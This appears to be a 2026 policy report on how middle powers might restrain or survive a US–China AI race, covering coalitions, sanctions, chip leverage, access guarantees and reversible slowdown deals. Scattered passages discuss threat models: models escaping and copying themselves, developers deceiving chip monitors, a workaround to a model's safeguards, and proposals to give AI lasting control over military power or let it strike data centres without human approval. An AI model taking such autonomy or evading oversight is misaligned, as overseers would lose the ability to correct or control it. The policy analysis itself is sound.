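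MSADS also calls the proposed escalation ladder a warning, but its higher steps are probably threats by Schelling's definition. If a French missile hit an American data centre, France would risk a devastating response, so its leaders might well decide at the last moment not to fire. A statement that Europe would protect its nuclear forces against AI-assisted attack is a genuine warning, because Europe would have good reason to do so anyway.

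### Leverage over chips and markets

MIRI argues that a partial coalition can work if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The middle powers have most of the leading factories and the machines that equip them, but not the main chip designers. Under an embargo, the superpowers could also keep using the chips they already have.

The MSADS author's growth figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods increase what developers can do with a given chip about tenfold a year, so effective compute grows about 45-fold a year. If an embargo stopped all growth in hardware, effective compute would still grow tenfold a year, and a superpower would need about 20 months to make what was previously a year's progress. A three-year embargo would therefore delay it by about 14 months. The delay could be longer,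 because researchers need chips to test new methods, or shorter, if companies had stockpiles or moved chips from other work to training.

That would be a useful delay, but it would not affect the superpowers equally. American companies depend on Taiwan's factories, while export controls already deny China most of the same goods. A chip embargo on both countries would therefore damage American AI much more than Chinese AI, at least at first, and Washington would probably see it as help for Beijing.

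The United States could also retaliate within the same supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, and much of the leading chip-design software is American. If each side withheld what the other needed, the coalition might have trouble producing the chips that made it powerful.

The coalition's market is a second source of pressure, because American AI companies would lose customers if members stopped importing their services. But members would lose access to some of the world's best AI. American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Without American services, members' companies could fall behind competitors outside the coalition, and would lobby for exceptions.

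MSADS instead proposes using the same leverage to get access to frontier AI. Domestic businesses would be much easier to win over to this plan, but the coalition would then depend on the companies it was trying to restrain.

### Dividing the coalition

Joint action spreads retaliation across a coalition's members only if the target retaliates against all of them. Washington could instead offer one member cheap chips and threaten another with tariffs. The MSADS paper points out that the United States can threaten its allies more easily than they can threaten it, because it has more economic tools. China could make similar offers to countries that depend on its trade or loans.

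India would be an obvious target for outsiders. If it left a coalition with the EU, the remaining members' share of the world's population would fall from 23% to 5%. India has also gained from outsiders' interest before. In 2008, the United States persuaded nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their inspection rule.

Taiwan and South Korea would be even easier to pressure, because both rely on American military support. Taiwan could hardly cut off chips to the country it expects to help it resist a Chinese invasion. The coalition would therefore find it hardest to recruit the two countries whose factories it most needed. The Netherlands is in NATO, but it could at least act with the rest of the EU.

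The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* advises middle powers to work on safety with both superpowers. But old alliances and mistrust of China mean that Western countries will turn to Silicon Valley first. The institute suggests that countries could join as many AI safety groups as possible. A country can easily join several consultative groups, but it can't keep its privileged access to American chips if it joins a coalition that embargoes the United States.

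One of the middle-power agreement's authors has accepted that American pressure on individual members is a problem the first version didn't address, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These might keep a small country in, but they would also make governments more cautious about joining, and the coalition could hardly impose them on India or Germany without harming itself.

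The same author thinks conviction is the better protection against bribery. A government that expects an American superintelligence to end its country's independence, even if everything else goes well, has little reason to accept a bribe. Few governments have shown such conviction. The leaders who appealed for control of frontier models in September 2026 did not commit to sanctions.

### Penalties when a superpower expects to win

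Losses from economic penalties add up over time, so the penalties are weaker against a government that expects to build superintelligence soon. Suppose isolation would cost a superpower 5% of its GDP every year. If it expected to need ten years to build superintelligence, it would expect to lose half a year's output in total. If it expected to need two years, it would expect to lose only a tenth of a year's output, which superintelligence might repay many times over. To impose the same total cost in two years, the coalition would have to make its penalties five times as severe.

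Amadori and colleagues think diplomacy and trade might be enough early on, but they acknowledge that even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was close. One of them has said it would be surprising if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties. They hope sanctions could at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent.

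A coalition may not have enough time for this. MSADS presents the European Coal and Steel Community as an example of fast cooperation, but it took about 27 months to get from the French proposal to the first working institutions. The Community had only six members and active American support. A middle-power coalition would need many more members and would face American opposition.

The two plans also differ greatly on how quickly the leader could gain a decisive advantage once AI takes over AI research. Amadori and colleagues think the leader's advantage could soon become impossible to overcome. The MSADS plan assumes that even the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, because protecting a nuclear force is much easier than destroying it. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike support the longer estimate. If it is right, sanctions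 would have longer to work, but middle powers would also have less reason to fear immediate domination.

Sanctions could have more effect if the superpower's leaders already feared losing control, a fear that is a major factor in Roussel and colleagues' model. A government with serious doubts might treat sanctions as a good reason to stop, and could tell its companies that it had no choice. A government that expected to keep control and win would have much more reason to wait the sanctions out.

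### Threats against nuclear powers

Amadori and colleagues called nuclear red lines "exceedingly shaky", partly because a country would have no intermediate steps between making the threat and carrying it out. MSADS tries to solve this by adding smaller steps. France would try sanctions, cyberattacks and sabotage before considering a missile strike with conventional warheads, giving the United States several chances to back down first.

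According to the author, the United States would be unlikely to answer such a strike with nuclear weapons. Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, and France could retaliate against a nuclear attack. The author estimates that France's present arsenal could destroy about half the American economy and kill about 20% of the population.

The comparison with Ukraine is weak because Russia had invaded Ukraine before Ukraine's strikes, whereas a French strike would start a war. The United States could respond with conventional weapons, and France's nuclear deterrent might offer little protection against them. France would then have to accept the damage or threaten a nuclear war in which it would probably be destroyed. American commanders also might not know whether a missile from a French submarine carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

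An American president would find it hard to believe that France would take that risk over a research project. Delaney was far from certain that even China would act, and France is an American ally with fewer ways to do so. Britain's position is even weaker because its submarine missiles come from a shared pool kept in the United States.

A threat that seems empty can still be dangerous if the government making it means it. Washington might ignore a French warning, and France might then feel it had to act. Vague thresholds make this more likely, because American officials might not realise they had crossed one. MSADS says a US–Russian nuclear war would kill about 5.5 billion people through famine. Even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of such a war would mean about 55 million more deaths on average. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race has a high chance of killing everyone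 might still accept that risk, but only if the threat had a realistic chance of stopping the race.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the great powers should restrain themselves, reassure one another and become more resilient instead of threatening attacks. Much of MSADS would fit with this approach. European states could protect their nuclear forces, pool their leverage over chips and prepare plans for joint control without announcing that they might bomb an ally's data centres. They would give up the chance to shock other governments into cooperating, which the author considers a central purpose of the warnings, but they would also avoid giving Washington a reason to stop the coalition from forming.

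## Protecting a coalition's members while others race, 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). After this, governments that cannot stop an AI race had to work out how to stay safe while depending on AI that another country controls.

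The two products share an underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find.

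The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Washington first let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government. The public could then use Fable again, but at first only vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Less than two weeks before the suspension, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

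This order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It took effect the same day, whereas chip controls take years to slow a country's AI.

European politicians and researchers called the Anthropic shutdown a wake-up call but drew different conclusions. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable and should secure access to them through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. The EU then moved closer to Washington in late June by joining Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure AI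 supply chains, although France had at first objected.

### The cost of being cut off

A state that loses access to closed models can still run open-weight ones, so the gap between the two roughly measures what it would lose. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago closed models first reached the scores of today's open ones. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A government willing to rely on Ergo but not on a Chinese model would therefore lose nearly six months rather than three.

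Three months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to everyday work.

The gap also stays constant only while companies keep releasing open models, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on that. If releases stopped on the day of a cut-off, a state that began three months behind would be 15 months behind after a year. The state would also need enough chips to run the models it had downloaded, and the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

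The June suspension cost most users much less than three months of progress, because Anthropic's older models kept working throughout.

### How long defenders have

The same kind of gap shows how long defenders have before a new hacking ability spreads. Once an open model has the ability, anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. Barry's October 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model for cyber tasks matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have about half a year to find and fix the flaws that a new closed model can exploit.

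The UK's AI Security Institute similarly estimated that open models are four to seven months behind frontier models. They were about four months behind on 70 separate tasks and about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute is less confident in the second figure because it rests on fewer scenarios. If both are right, criminals will get useful individual skills some months before they can automate a whole attack.

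Only defenders who can use the closed model get the full half-year. A country without access would get the new ability on the same day as the criminals. This is probably the most serious harm from a cut-off, and a general measure such as Raschka's doesn't capture it. A hostile government with its own closed models might be ready even sooner.

If the best AI models are only slightly ahead of those available to everyone, a coalition loses less when it is cut off from the best ones, but its defenders have less time to prepare before others get the same capabilities. A wide gap has the opposite effects. To be safe from both dangers, a coalition needs access to the best models and a long delay before everyone else gets them.

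Defenders also have to work faster within that period. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn those fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Waiting to send out a fix after publishing it has become dangerous. In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerabilities known as "Black October" strained the specialists who respond to cyberattacks (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

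Governments can give hospitals, power companies and other essential services early access to the best models, pay to repair widely used free software, and keep critical systems off the public internet. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the government would strengthen its own cyber defences and consider making companies report serious AI incidents (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026).

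Biological defence targets the physical steps between an AI's advice and an outbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and refuse dangerous sequences. Health agencies can look for new pathogens in sewage, stockpile masks and keep vaccine factories ready. None of this requires knowing which model an attacker used or which country built it, so it is useful whether or not anyone signs a treaty. The main gap, also seen in the trade in nuclear technology, is that a DNA supplier outside the coalition could sell to customers that members had refused.

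### Guaranteed access

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, wants allied governments to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, an ally could host secure data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies once they are publicly traded, or use so much AI that losing its business would hurt them. Davidson argues that hosting also helps the companies, because data centres abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government.

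A contract with Anthropic would not have helped anyone in June, however, because the company obeyed the order the same day, even though it thought the order was mistaken. A reliable guarantee has to bind the US government or ensure that it would lose something by cutting off access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends agreements between governments that specify when either side may suspend access. Even these would probably contain an exception for national security, the reason Washington gave in June.

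Customers can reduce the damage themselves by making it easy to change suppliers. Chatham House proposes that governments buy only AI systems that work with several suppliers' models, and arrange replacements and funding in advance. A hospital that could switch models in a day would lose only the difference in quality between them.

### Shared computing power and models

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks allied democracies should build frontier models together. In an interview with Reed, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, though not all of that is for AI. The allies' annual budget would be less than a fifth of that, spread across several governments. Leicht's own *Import Imperatives* warns against assuming that a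 country that takes frontier AI seriously must build its own.

Brookings proposes a more modest plan, "modular sovereignty", for Europe, Japan, South Korea and others. They would share what requires scale, such as computing power, testing and some large training runs, but each country would keep control of how it used the results. The group would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. Governments would promise in advance to buy from one another's suppliers, so that those suppliers had enough customers to raise money.

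This plan would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings thinks Europe's most plausible funding sources could provide only tens of billions. It would also leave American control over hardware in place. Japan's Noetra project, for example, which develops AI for robots and factories, has 44 investors but plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models as a reserve. A stockpile would protect existing services for a few years but do little for a project that needed more chips every year to stay near the frontier.

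### Bargaining with the supply chain

Members can also make themselves hard to replace. Under some plans, the Netherlands and South Korea would use their positions in the chip supply chain to force the superpowers to stop racing. They could use the same leverage to demand only that AI services remain available to members. This is a much smaller demand, and American AI companies would have a commercial reason to support it.

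Chatham House advises each country to look for one or two niches where it could lead and to block foreign takeovers of the companies involved. It considers Britain's failure to keep the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, a major strategic loss.

Davidson goes further, proposing that allies prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses them access. Davidson admits this is far outside mainstream opinion, but argues that allies have no bargaining power unless they can credibly go elsewhere. Brookings thinks that using these positions to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. The United States could respond by restricting advanced chips or making security cooperation conditional.

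A recent dispute gives Davidson some support. When President Trump threatened to seize Greenland and impose tariffs on anyone who objected, European governments prepared their own trade measures, and Trump settled for a security agreement. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* also credits a sharp fall in financial market confidence, so the episode doesn't prove that European pressure would have been enough on its own. AI companies' dependence on investors might give allies similar help in a dispute over chips.

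Washington might still break a bargain over chips once it had superintelligence. As a remedy, Davidson suggests giving allies kill switches for American data centres, an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Washington broke the agreement, the allies could disable or destroy the machines their chips had made possible. A related idea is to put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

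When Washington suspended access in June, it cited a security flaw and reversed the decision within three weeks. Allies holding a kill switch would have had to decide whether the suspension was a betrayal or a misunderstanding, and could not have undone a wrong decision. A hacker or a hostile state might also gain control of the switch. The United States would have to accept these risks while it still needed allied chips, and Davidson expects the idea to become realistic only late in the race, once governments understand how much is at stake.

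### Safety conditions on market access

A coalition with many customers can make safety a condition of selling to them. Members could require companies to pass independent tests, report serious incidents and explain how they protect their models from theft. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) points out that companies already have to follow the AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act to do business in the EU. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American companies. If members adopted the same rules, a company would find it harder to play one market off against another.

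These conditions protect people from the products they use. They have much less effect on models that a company uses only internally, and automated AI research would probably begin with those models. A coalition could ask for information about them too, but a company might delay its products in that market rather than provide it. The conditions also don't help when the US government stops the sale, as it did in June.

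### If one country pulls far ahead

Davidson also wants nuclear-armed allies to keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The aim is to make the allies' other demands harder to ignore, without using the weapons. Such a force might deter conquest, but it would not restore access to AI or stop criminals. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea rely on American ones, which would do little to protect them from American dominance.

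Davidson's last line of defence is to influence what superintelligence will agree to do. Allies would first ask for a pause. If they were refused, they would demand that the United States build its AI to reject any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. Davidson argues, optimistically, that the United States would give up only conquest, which it doesn't especially want, in return for economic cooperation and safety from attack.

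The promise would be hard to make permanent. A government could retrain the AI, replace it with a more powerful one or use its army to shut down the data centres. To rule this out, the government would have to give AI lasting control over its own military and political power, which Davidson accepts might seem insane to Americans. Foreign inspectors would have to establish how developers had trained the model and also judge whether the AI would win a conflict with its own government, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

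The plan also assumes that developers can reliably give a superintelligence the values they choose. If they can't, the promise is worth little, and allies have a stronger reason to insist on the pause. Davidson suggests smaller demands for now, such as publishing the rules that govern AI used by the US government and designing military AI to obey international law.

### Four possible futures

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that the best mix of measures depends on how fast frontier AI improves and how far it is ahead of open-source and other cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". These two variables produce four scenarios, including "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the gap is large.

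| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slower progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy. Computing power drives rapid gains, developers stop others from distilling their models, and American chip controls keep China behind. As models become more useful for hacking and war, security agencies push to limit who can have them. The public would not get the best systems, though some allied governments still might.

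The Carnegie report rates supply-chain leverage more highly than any other measure. It helps in almost every scenario and is most valuable in the dangerous ones, where Washington has the strongest reasons to restrict access. But it takes many years to build. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, so a country that starts looking for a niche today may find one too late if the race is fast.

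The same two variables give a rough idea of how the other measures would fare.

| Measure | With a large gap | With a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreements | Very valuable, but hardest to enforce | Less important, because substitutes exist |
| Shared frontier models | Most needed, but most expensive | Easier to build, but may duplicate free ones |
| Market conditions | Weaker, because buyers have few alternatives | Stronger on sellers, but hard to apply to downloads |
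| Cyber defence | More time to prepare, if members have access | Urgent, because attackers catch up quickly |
| Biological defence | Useful | Useful and urgent |

Open models are about three months behind, so the world at the end of 2026 looks closer to the right-hand column, although Washington has already used the kind of restriction expected in the left-hand column. A three-month lag is a minor inconvenience when models improve slowly, but it becomes a serious military disadvantage when they improve very fast. Defence against cyberattacks and pathogens is the safest early investment because members would want it in all four scenarios and wouldn't need Washington's permission to start.

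### One common project or four national choices

Chatham House and Brookings both think middle powers should give up on complete self-sufficiency, which the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge also calls unachievable. Chatham House, writing four months before the suspension, suggests that each country specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. Brookings, writing three months after the suspension, instead recommends a common effort.

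They disagree most about alignment. Chatham House thinks it can be the most rational choice for a country with serious security threats and little technical capacity. Brookings fears that this kind of dependence would gradually turn into subordination. The June order supports Brookings's view because it made no exception for close allies. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the order also shut out American users and Washington soon withdrew it.

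Chatham House and Brookings also see Japan and the EU differently. Chatham House presents Japan as a successful hedger that combines American computing power with its own language models, whereas Brookings wants Japan to help lead a coalition. Chatham House treats the EU as the most developed example of sharing, but Brookings sees national governments there competing over who will host the computers and whose company will benefit. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion in public money for as many as seven large AI computing centres. Brookings says the public commitment had shrunk over the previous 18 months.

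The Brookings plan suits countries with strong manufacturers and money to invest. A poorer country with neither would bring little to such a group and would probably do better to hedge, using open-weight models where it can.

### The sceptical case

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller countries already depend dangerously on larger ones, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. On this view, the countries that most need to bargain have the least leverage. Brookings' account of Pax Silica gives the example of a draft US State Department letter that would tell signatories they could not also join "duplicative" initiatives that conflicted with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it, but wording that broad could apply to an independent project by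 American allies.

Middle powers also disagree about whom they need protection from. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to unite, and nine months later the Hindustan Times essay described the response as patchy. Brazil, India and South Africa saw little reason for Canada to lead them. Many poorer countries had long regarded the United States as a bully, so they did not share Canada's regret for the old order. Even close partners don't always act together. Britain, for instance, did not sign the September appeal for control of frontier models.

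Companies may also resist. Most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence, according to a researcher at France's national research centre cited in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The EU already depends on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its important digital products, services and infrastructure. A government that made its companies use weaker models would be asking them to accept worse performance every day to guard against a cut-off that has so far lasted less than three weeks.

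Some protective measures could make the race worse. A successful allied frontier project would add another competitor that has reasons to hurry and could lose control of its AI. Davidson acknowledges that a world with more strong powers might be more prone to war and less able to contain biological weapons, and that alerting governments to superintelligence could speed up its arrival. Davidson still favours stronger middle powers, partly because they could press the United States and China to slow down. Better cyber defences and disease monitoring carry much less of this risk, since they protect members without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

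## Keeping the option of later restraint open, summer 2026

Governments that won't restrict frontier AI today may want to in a few years, perhaps after a serious accident, but by then they may no longer be able to. Several plans from the summer of 2026 address this problem. In testimony to Canadian MPs published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI called the goal an "off-switch", meaning the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop AI development, whether or not it is used.

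### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In August 2026, Barnett identified 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rated how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | Existing chips spread too widely to track | Developers learn to deceive chip monitors |
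| A new method makes training far cheaper, or running models for longer makes them dangerous | Chip production spreads too widely to track | AI companies gain political influence |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Developers learn to train across many small clusters | States refuse foreign inspectors |
| Someone releases or steals such a model | Limits on research fail | States won't enforce the rules |
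| A model escapes that can copy and run itself | Society comes to depend on AI | |
| | AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers go to war | |

Three of the five worst cases involve a model that already exists. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help build a dangerous successor, even if the model itself is harmless, so a model that automates AI research could qualify. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training leaves many copies on different chips, and one could be taken out of the building before any government starts monitoring. If a model could find computers to run on by itself, governments might have to consider shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Barnett thinks even these measures might fail.

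Governments could cause some of the difficult cases themselves. A state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres. Tracking a large share of the world's chips may not be enough, since the rest could still support a dangerous training run.

Barnett rates the refusal to admit inspectors, a common reason for dismissing AI treaties as unrealistic, as reversible. Leaders can change their minds about inspectors after a shock, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good reason to prepare before governments agree on anything. The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, though, and some may be too optimistic. A company powerful enough to block regulation could be very hard to rein in.

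### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Suppose a treaty starts with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls k-fold each year, members can keep that capability out of reach only by lowering the limit, after t years, to

10^24 / k^t.

Barnett's range for k runs from 3 to 60. The table applies both figures to 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

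| Years after the treaty starts | Limit if k is 3 | Time 16 H100s take to reach it | Limit if k is 60 | Time 16 H100s take to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 12 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

Over three years, the limit has to fall 27-fold at the slow rate and 216,000-fold at the fast rate. A lower limit is easy to write into the treaty but hard to enforce on small clusters. If members wanted a banned run to take two years on an unmonitored cluster, then even at the slow rate they would have to limit each owner to less than one H100 by the third year.

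The fast rate probably overstates what would happen under a treaty. Algorithms improved that quickly while companies could test ideas on enormous clusters, and a treaty would take many of those clusters away. Even at the slow rate, Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research.

Inspectors could interview researchers regularly about their work, though that would achieve little once AI systems did the research. If developers learned to train a model across many small sites, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a capable state might evade both. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

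### What governments could do now

Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, so governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Barnett therefore wants them to act early, in five areas:

- Find existing chips, stop smuggling, and require new chips to prove where they are in order to work. Small customers would mostly rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspection later.
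- Develop monitors that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attack by a state.
- Make developers report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers.
- Exchange information with China about large data centres and AI progress.

None of this commits a government to slowing down. Most of it would also help enforce milder rules, such as a requirement to use certain safety methods in training.

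However, two of Barnett's concerns conflict. Renting chips from a few large companies makes the hardware easier to track, but it also gives those companies more of the political influence that Barnett fears.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, describes a deal meant to remain reversible after it takes effect. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The scenario is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

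Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban rapid automated AI research and make companies publish how they train their models. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so no single project would gain overwhelming power. In the mid-2030s, development would pause with AI systems at roughly the level of the best human experts, and those systems would help researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe.

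Countries would keep building data centres throughout. Developers could then afford safer training methods even if these needed ten times as much compute. But if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more hardware than before. Plan A therefore includes two ways for a country to destroy compute that its rival has built under the deal:

- New American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States.
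- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other could easily seize them. The owner would probably wreck the chips first, and nobody would have to fire missiles at a target near Washington or Beijing.

Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would also keep a protected reserve of compute about as large as what it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, both countries should then be roughly back where they started.

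*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another of the scenario's authors, explains why the sites have to be near the rival. If they were further away, the owner might successfully defend them, the two countries might fight over them, or neither country might bother to destroy them. Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host the sites, and Kokotajlo would look for other countries if they didn't.

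### How long the chips stay trackable

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, summarises the estimates in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and large data centres' power use. A secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI improvement. Within a few decades, though, ordinary university hardware might be able to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every such machine. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose before then.

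These estimates depend heavily on slowing research. Even at Barnett's slow rate, ten years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 59,000-fold. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, regulators would deliberately hold algorithms back, but new methods would also be published, and a secret project could use them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38% of all AI progress would leak to such a project under full publication, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. It puts the chance that a secret project would overtake the deal, or be on course to, at around 20%. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says it is still quite uncertain about secret projects.

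The paper rates collapse as more likely than successful cheating, with a roughly 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. The provisions for destroying compute therefore matter a great deal.

### Whether rivals would destroy the compute

Work on hardware guarantees, which are limits built into the chips themselves, suggests judging these provisions by how much advantage they would give the first country to defect. The deal that gives the least advantage would be the most stable, because each country would have less reason to cheat and less reason to fear that its rival will cheat first.

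Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make the advantage enormous. World compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. A runaway that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

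The one-day figure is probably too short. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips a company has. But even a two-week race would leave a rival very little time to detect the cheating and respond.

The rival might also choose not to respond. Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If China destroys the American data centres, it can expect to lose its own. Both countries would then fall back on their reserves, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's. China would have damaged its economy and worsened its position in the race. Davidson adds that China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild. By then, factories and robots like these might make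 up most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo replies that destruction *should* be extremely costly, because otherwise governments would threaten it over every trade dispute. He expects a government to use it only against something worse, such as a rival about to gain control of the world. If other countries weren't frightened enough to act, he argues, the project would probably be less dangerous than today's race. This is reasonable when the danger is obvious, but the authors worry most that regulators will approve a project that only looks safe, in which case nobody would destroy anything.

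One of Davidson's remedies is to let AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with people in charge, a government that thinks it is about to lose exposed data centres may strike first.

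Davidson would rather ban new data centres and chip factories at the start, and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal then failed, countries would need years to build the hardware for a very fast race. Members could also add hardware later if they decided that was safer, but would be very reluctant to tear down valuable data centres. Kokotajlo finds the idea reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

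Barnett's ratings support Kokotajlo on this point, since they put better algorithms in the "almost impossible" group. Surplus hardware is easier to remove, but only if governments are willing. Davidson's version therefore looks safer if the deal is likely to fail early, while Plan A is better if the deal lasts.

### What the authors say of the alternatives

The scenario also describes four other plans. Plan C resembles the strategy of spending an allied lead, and Plan B adds sabotage.

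| Plan | What the United States does | The authors' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race | People would probably lose control of AI |
| C | Spends its lead over China on safety rules | The lead buys only a few months |
| B | Does the same and sabotages Chinese AI | It still races, and risks a wider conflict |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down AI development | The shutdown would probably collapse, and the race would start again |

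Plans B, C and D can each serve as a fallback if negotiations fail. In the authors' short stories about these plans, talks fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. Barnett considers refusing inspections reversible, but that refusal is enough to leave only the plans the authors like least.

The authors only weakly prefer Plan A to a shutdown. One reader suggested dismantling the chip supply chain, including the factories and their machines, so that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years before a new race could begin. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more if few other chips existed.

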